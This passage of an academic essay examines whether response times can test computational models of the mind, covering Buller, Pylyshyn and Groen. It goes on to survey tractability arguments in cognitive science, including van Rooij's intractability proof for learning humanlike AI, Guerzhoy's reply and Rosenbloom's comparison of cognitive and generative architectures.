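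Passing the test is always provisional, because researchers can try only a handful of instructions and beliefs, and a different instruction might have affected the process.

### Buller's objection about time

Buller accepts that psychologists use response times to choose between models, but asks what justifies this. A computational model is an abstract description of a series of steps, without their durations, which depend on the physical system that carries them out. We can measure how long people take, but their reports are too coarse for us to count their elementary steps. Psychologists therefore have to compare the number of steps in a model with a person's response time, which works only if steps take regular amounts of time.

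Buller argues that a common view of mind and brain gives no reason to expect this. According to token physicalism, every individual mental state is some brain state, but mental states of the same type may be brain states of different types on different occasions. Type physicalism makes the stronger claim that each type of mental state corresponds to one type of brain state. (Buller has only humans in mind, so creatures with different brains could still think as we do.)

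Suppose people take longer to solve problem A than problem B. On one theory, A takes fourteen steps and B takes ten. On a rival theory, A takes ten and B takes fourteen. If every step takes the same time, the results favour the first theory. But Buller cites neuron firing times of between 0.2 and 0.5 milliseconds, depending on the type of neuron. If each step is one firing, a defender of the rival theory could say that the ten steps for A use slow neurons and take 5 milliseconds, while the fourteen steps for B use fast ones and take 2.8. The rival theory would then also predict that A takes longer.

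One natural reply is to repeat the measurement. If A takes longer every time and for everyone, it would be a strange coincidence if its steps always happened to use slower neurons. Buller agrees that this is improbable, but he thinks we judge it so only because we expect the regularity to have an explanation, and token physicalism does not provide one.

He says the explanation is straightforward under type physicalism. If problem A takes all the steps that problem B takes and some more, the brain goes through the same types of state for both problems, plus extra ones for A, so A must take longer.

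This argument fails if the two problems use different steps. Ten slow steps can take longer than fourteen fast ones even if each type of step always has the same type of brain state. Buller therefore also requires each theory to assign specific brain states to its computational states. Researchers could then work out, before timing anyone, how long each problem should take. A theory's supporters might change the assignment afterwards to fit the data, but that would count against them, and they could use only sequences of brain states that the laws of neuroscience allow.

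If Buller is right, psychologists have to study programs and brains together. This conflicts with a claim he quotes from Pylyshyn's 1980 article, that we can answer questions about mental algorithms "without appealing to the material embodiment of the algorithm".

### Whether a fixed architecture is enough

Pylyshyn's architecture supplies part of what Buller asks for. It specifies which operations are basic and when a person is performing the same one again. The rival theory could no longer posit just any steps for problem B, because the steps would have to be operations supported by evidence from other tasks.

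But the architecture does not by itself determine how long an operation lasts. As *The Place of Time in Cognition* points out, Pylyshyn regarded duration as a property of the physical system, not of the type of mental event. Two systems with the same architecture could run at different speeds, and one system could even, in principle, take a different amount of time each time it performed the same operation. So the roughly steady relation between steps and time is a further assumption, and Buller is right to ask for a defence of it.

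The defence does not require type physicalism, though. Suppose a child's brain has two ways of adding one, which take 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, and uses each half the time regardless of the sum. Each count then takes 0.4 seconds on average, so over many trials three counts average about 1.2 seconds and seven counts about 2.8. Response times would still rank the sums correctly, even though one type of mental step had two types of brain state. The ranking could fail only if the brain tended to use the faster way on the harder sums. Token physicalism allows for this but gives no reason to expect it.

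Type physicalism would not be sufficient either. A single type of brain state might last longer on some occasions than on others, unless we define types so that all instances of a type have similar durations. Either way, the psychologist needs regular timing and can look for it directly. In Groen's study, a straight line relating time to the number of counts fitted the averages fairly well for 20 children. This is some evidence of regular timing, though it also depends on assuming that those children were counting.

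Buller suggests in a note that response times are reliable only for automatic processes, because distraction, tiredness and nerves affect anything under conscious control. This seems too strict, since counting up is fairly deliberate and its response times still showed a pattern when Groen averaged them over several days.

He also considers people who lose an ability through brain damage and later recover it, presumably using a different part of the brain. This looks like the same mental process in a new physical form. Buller replies that the process may not really be the same, or that the brain states may be of the same type under a better classification. A psychologist can use response times without settling this. If the steps are the same but each now takes longer, a new series of measurements could establish the new speed.

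Buller's further condition is harder to avoid. To compare a problem that takes seven counts with one that takes two retrievals from memory, we have to know how long a count and a retrieval last. We might learn this from brain research, but we could also estimate the time for a count in one task and use it to predict times in another. Groen's revised estimate was 0.41 seconds per count. If the same children took about 0.41 seconds per number when they silently counted up from 4 without adding anything, the model would gain support from a prediction made in advance. If they took 0.2 seconds, its supporters would have to explain the difference.

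Such estimates would meet Pylyshyn's demand for independent evidence without assigning brain states. But the existing figures are not very reassuring. In their pilot study, Suppes and Groen estimated that a count took 0.71 seconds, well above Groen's later figure. The children and the sums were different, so both results could be right. But until someone measures the same children on both kinds of task, we do not know whether a count is a stable mental operation or just the slope of a line fitted to one set of sums.

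## How the work was received, and complexity theory in cognitive science to 2026

### The chapter after 1979

Deciding whether a count is a real mental operation is one case of Pylyshyn's grain problem. In 1983 Ringle, the editor of the 1979 collection, used the problem to warn AI researchers against comparing programs with people too loosely. He argued that even after a researcher sets aside everything in a person's performance that has no bearing on the program, what remains may be too complex to match with any of the program's steps. He thought researchers had often overlooked this and made extravagant claims for programs that resembled people only superficially.

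One of Ringle's examples was a text-analysis program that Silva and Dwiggins described in 1980. It represented a text on several levels, with sentences and phrases at the bottom and more concise, abstract content higher up. Silva and Dwiggins believed that readers also build representations with several levels, and they described the program's output as approximating a human's understanding. Ringle objected that understanding involves far more than this. A table of contents also puts general headings above specific ones, so having such levels is not enough for understanding.

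Ringle saw no general solution. He recommended that AI researchers and psychologists work together on each comparison, as Robertson, Black and Johnson had done in 1982 when they tested features of a dialogue program on human subjects. The advice is sensible, but a joint team still has to decide what counts as one step.

The linguist Norbert Hornstein reviewed Ringle's collection in the *Journal of Philosophy* (1981, pp. 408–415). Haugeland's *Mind Design* reprinted Pylyshyn's chapter the same year, but later editions seem to have dropped it. According to Penguin Random House's description, the second edition kept only four essays from the first. Pylyshyn is still among its contributors, but almost certainly for a later article with the philosopher Jerry Fodor about modelling the mind as a network of simple connected units. *Mind Design III*, edited by Carl Craver and Colin Klein, contains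 nothing by Pylyshyn, although it still has the essays by Newell and Simon and by Searle.

Relative complexity evidence has had a more lasting influence than the chapter. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, part of Michael Dawson's 2022 textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, presents such evidence as a standard way to test a theory and credits the method to Pylyshyn's 1980 article and 1984 book.

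Dawson gives another reason to care about primitive operations. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had argued that explaining one mental process by others leads to an infinite regress, since each of the others needs explaining too. The regress stops if the analysis reaches operations so simple that a physical mechanism can explain them. For example, in the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz explained colour vision by proposing three kinds of detector, though he had no anatomical evidence for them. Twentieth-century researchers found that the detectors are cone cells in the retina with different light-sensitive pigments, and could explain how each responds to light without appealing to another mental process.

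Response times can help to find the right breakdown. In visual search, people look for an object that differs from the others on display. They find a red object among green ones equally fast however many green ones there are, but they take longer to find a red circle among red squares and green circles as the number of objects grows. Anne Treisman inferred that vision registers simple features, such as colour, across the whole display at once, but that attention must move to one location at a time to find a combination of features. Jeremy Wolfe later proposed that the early stage also guides attention towards likely locations. Both theories allow response times to rise in searches for combinations, so to tell the theories apart, psychologists have to compare how steeply the times rise, not just which displays are harder.

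Dawson also used errors to rank problems. In one study, very simple artificial neural networks called perceptrons learned to estimate the chance of a reward from two cues. In some conditions the cues signalled a reward when both were present, and in others when exactly one was. The reward was also more likely in some conditions than in others. The networks did worst when the signal was exactly one cue and the reward was unlikely, and people were also less accurate in the conditions where the networks did poorly. Dawson proposed the perceptron as a plausible model of how people learn probabilities. This evidence is rather weak, because with only four combinations of conditions, an unrelated model would have had a one in four chance of doing worst on the same one.

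### Theories that would take too long

Complexity can also count against a theory before any experiment, if the theory requires more computation than a realistic mind could finish. Cherniak's *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988) applied this argument to the common philosophical assumption that we must interpret rational people as having consistent beliefs.

A truth table can show whether a set of beliefs is consistent. It has a line for every combination of true and false basic statements, and the beliefs are consistent if at least one line makes them all true. Each extra basic statement doubles the number of lines, so 138 independent statements need 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks a line in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 3 × 10²³ lines a second. If it had started at the Big Bang, which he put at 20 billion years ago, it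 would have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines by now.

An adult has far more than 138 beliefs. Cherniak roughly estimated that a whole mind contains three million items, including words, facts, memories, goals and patterns for recognising and doing things. He complained that researchers worked out their models on very small cases and assumed that the models would extend to a complete mind. He expected the mind's real program to be quick but logically unreliable, and so large and disorderly that nobody could ever verify that a copy of it was correct.

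The truth table is a crude method, though. If someone believes both P and not-P, we can find the contradiction without looking at anything else. To show that the task itself is too hard, we need a result that covers every method. Isaac, Szymanik and Verbrugge (2014), in *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science*, explain how complexity theory supplies one. They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. Deciding whether a set of statements can all be true is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would provide one for all of them, and computer scientists generally assume that none exists. (Problems that are at least this hard, whether or not their solutions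 are quick to check, are NP-hard.)

Isaac and colleagues report that John Tsotsos made a similar argument about vision. Visual search is NP-complete in its most general form, in which the viewer has no information beyond the image. A plausible theory of vision therefore has to let the viewer's knowledge narrow the search. Someone who knows that the target is a red circle can check objects one at a time instead of considering every possible group of them.

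Marcello Frixione made this kind of argument an explicit principle in 2001, and the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij developed it in 2008 as the tractable cognition thesis. According to *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, the thesis is that people have only cognitive capacities they can exercise in a realistic time with their limited resources. A stricter version, the P-cognition thesis, equates these capacities with problems that can be solved in polynomial time.

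This argument largely avoids the grain problem. A machine's primitive operations affect how many steps a look-up takes, and can change which sum seems hardest. But Isaac and colleagues cite the widely accepted view that any two realistic machines differ by at most a polynomial amount in the work they need to do. A polynomial difference can't make an exponential search tractable, and neither can the brain's ability to do many things at once, which helps only as much as faster hardware would.

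The drawback is that the argument distinguishes far fewer theories. It cannot settle whether a child counts up from the first number or the larger one, since both methods are easily tractable. It can rule out only theories that are intractable whatever basic steps are chosen.

### Which features make a problem hard

Polynomial time is an imperfect measure of what people can manage. A method that takes n¹⁰ steps is polynomial, but for 50 items it needs about 98 quadrillion steps, almost ninety times as many as trying every subset. Isaac and colleagues also describe a non-polynomial growth rate that stays below n² until n has more than 9,500 digits. The boundary between polynomial and non-polynomial time describes what happens as problems grow without limit, but a person may never meet a problem with more than a few dozen parts.

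Critics also object that the theory classifies problems by their worst cases. Some NP-hard problems are difficult for only a small share of inputs, and people might rarely encounter those inputs. Isaac and colleagues reply that one can also analyse average cases and compare the results with people's accuracy and response times. This reply is fair, but average-case analysis requires some knowledge of which cases people encounter.

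Defenders of an intractable theory can also argue that people only approximate the answer. Herbert Simon had long argued that people use rough rules to solve an easier problem than the one they face. But many NP-hard problems have no efficient method even for a good approximation, so a psychologist who makes this argument has to say what people compute instead and show that it is tractable.

Van Rooij proposed asking which features of a problem make it hard. An example adapted from Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) illustrates this. A customer at a salad bar wants the best possible salad, but ingredients that taste good separately may taste awful together, as Stenseke thinks sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple do. The customer may therefore have to consider every combination.

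Suppose the bar has 50 ingredients, but only five affect how any of the others taste. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to include or leave out those five. For each way, the customer can go through the 50 ingredients once, adding any of the others that would improve that salad. This takes 32 × 50 = 1,600 steps. In general it takes 2ᵏ × n steps, where n is the number of ingredients and k is the number that affect others.

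| Ingredients (n) | Every combination | 2ᵏ × n with k = 5 | 2ᵏ × n with k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 34 million | 800 | about 26 million |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 1,600 | about 52 million |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 3,200 | about 105 million |

The number of steps doubles when the size of the bar, n, doubles, and it also doubles with each increase of one in k, the number of ingredients that affect others. Complexity theorists call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable, because the number of steps grows only polynomially with n as long as k stays fixed. Van Rooij proposed that people can solve problems of this kind when the quantity that makes the work grow so quickly, here k, is usually small in practice. Her proposal allows many theories that the P-cognition thesis would exclude.

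It also makes testable predictions. If people really choose salads this way, they should cope well with a large bar but become slow or make mistakes when many of the ingredients interact. If they did equally well with 20 interacting ingredients, that would count against the theory. Without such a test, a theorist could defend almost any intractable theory by finding a quantity that makes it tractable and claiming that the quantity is small.

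By 2024 researchers were using tractability to develop theories as well as to reject them. *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* treats it as a constraint on which capacities a plausible theory can attribute to people. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, published the same year, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues advised theorists who find that a theory is intractable to look for the smallest change that would make it tractable while keeping its main idea. If there is no such change, the theorists should reconsider why they wanted the theory. Their article cites Pylyshyn's 1987 book on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of one's beliefs a new event affects, but not the 1978 article or the 1979 chapter.

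Stenseke extends the tractability constraint to ethics. A moral theory might require people to choose the plan with the best consequences, but the number of possible plans grows too quickly for them to compare every one. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and that tractability also limits what a moral theory can reasonably require of people. This leaves room for theories that require only a good enough choice.

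### Learned models of the mind

The 2024 article by van Rooij and colleagues also argues that no practical method could build a humanlike mind by learning from human behaviour. It describes an imaginary engineer who may use any learning method and can collect error-free examples of situations and people's responses to them. The engineer needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program, below a given size, that picks humanlike responses slightly more often than guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that such a program exists, and their theorem states that the engineer's task is still intractable. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the proof requires the method to work for any pattern of situations and responses that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns that no human would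 produce. Real human behaviour has much more structure, which a learning method can exploit. The same proof would show that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although programs have done so since 2012. Guerzhoy's objection is correct, but it leaves open how hard it is to learn from actual human behaviour, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that humanlike AI is achievable. The theorem therefore sets no limit on present AI systems and does not support the article's claim that they must be wrong in "exponentially many situations".

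A year later, *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (Rosenbloom, 2025) compared two kinds of theory of the whole mind. Cognitive architectures, such as Anderson's ACT-R and the Soar system that Newell developed with John Laird and Rosenbloom, have separate memories and procedures and work mostly on symbols. Generative theories treat large language models as models of the mind. Rosenbloom divides each into a fixed architecture and the variable content it works on, such as Soar's knowledge or a language model's learned parameters. This division is close to Pylyshyn's distinction between the functional architecture and the programs that run on it.

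Tractability is one of many criteria in the comparison, which Rosenbloom sets out more fully in a 2026 work. He uses the term more broadly than complexity theorists do, to cover both how fast the amount of computation grows as a system acquires more content and whether the system finishes in time for its task. Neither training nor running a basic language model involves a search that grows exponentially, but training can mean fitting trillions of parameters to an enormous amount of data. Soar learns a little at a time while it runs, but it may have to search through many sequences of moves, so it needs further knowledge to keep the search small, much as GPS used differences from the goal.

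Rosenbloom thinks generative architectures are more tractable than cognitive architectures when both are considered without their content, but that complete cognitive systems are more tractable than complete generative systems. He warns that this could change if developers gave language models the abilities they lacked, such as deliberate reasoning and learning while in use, or gave cognitive systems as much knowledge as language models have. The comparison is already less clear for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because they can take more steps on harder problems.

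Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3 trained further on the results of 160 psychology experiments, revives Pylyshyn's question of the 1970s. Rosenbloom accepts that this approach may combine accuracy with breadth but criticises the result for lacking clear general principles. Even a perfect match with people's choices would establish only weak equivalence.

Counting a language model's operations would not help much either. A typical model does about the same amount of computation for each word it produces, so if it answers both 2 + 7 and 5 + 4 with the single word "nine", the count is no reason to expect one sum to be harder. A psychologist would have to look inside the trained network for the steps that lead to the answer. Rosenbloom thinks such an explanation would at best be "a cognitive theory of the generative theory". Someone would still have to test whether people take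 the same steps.
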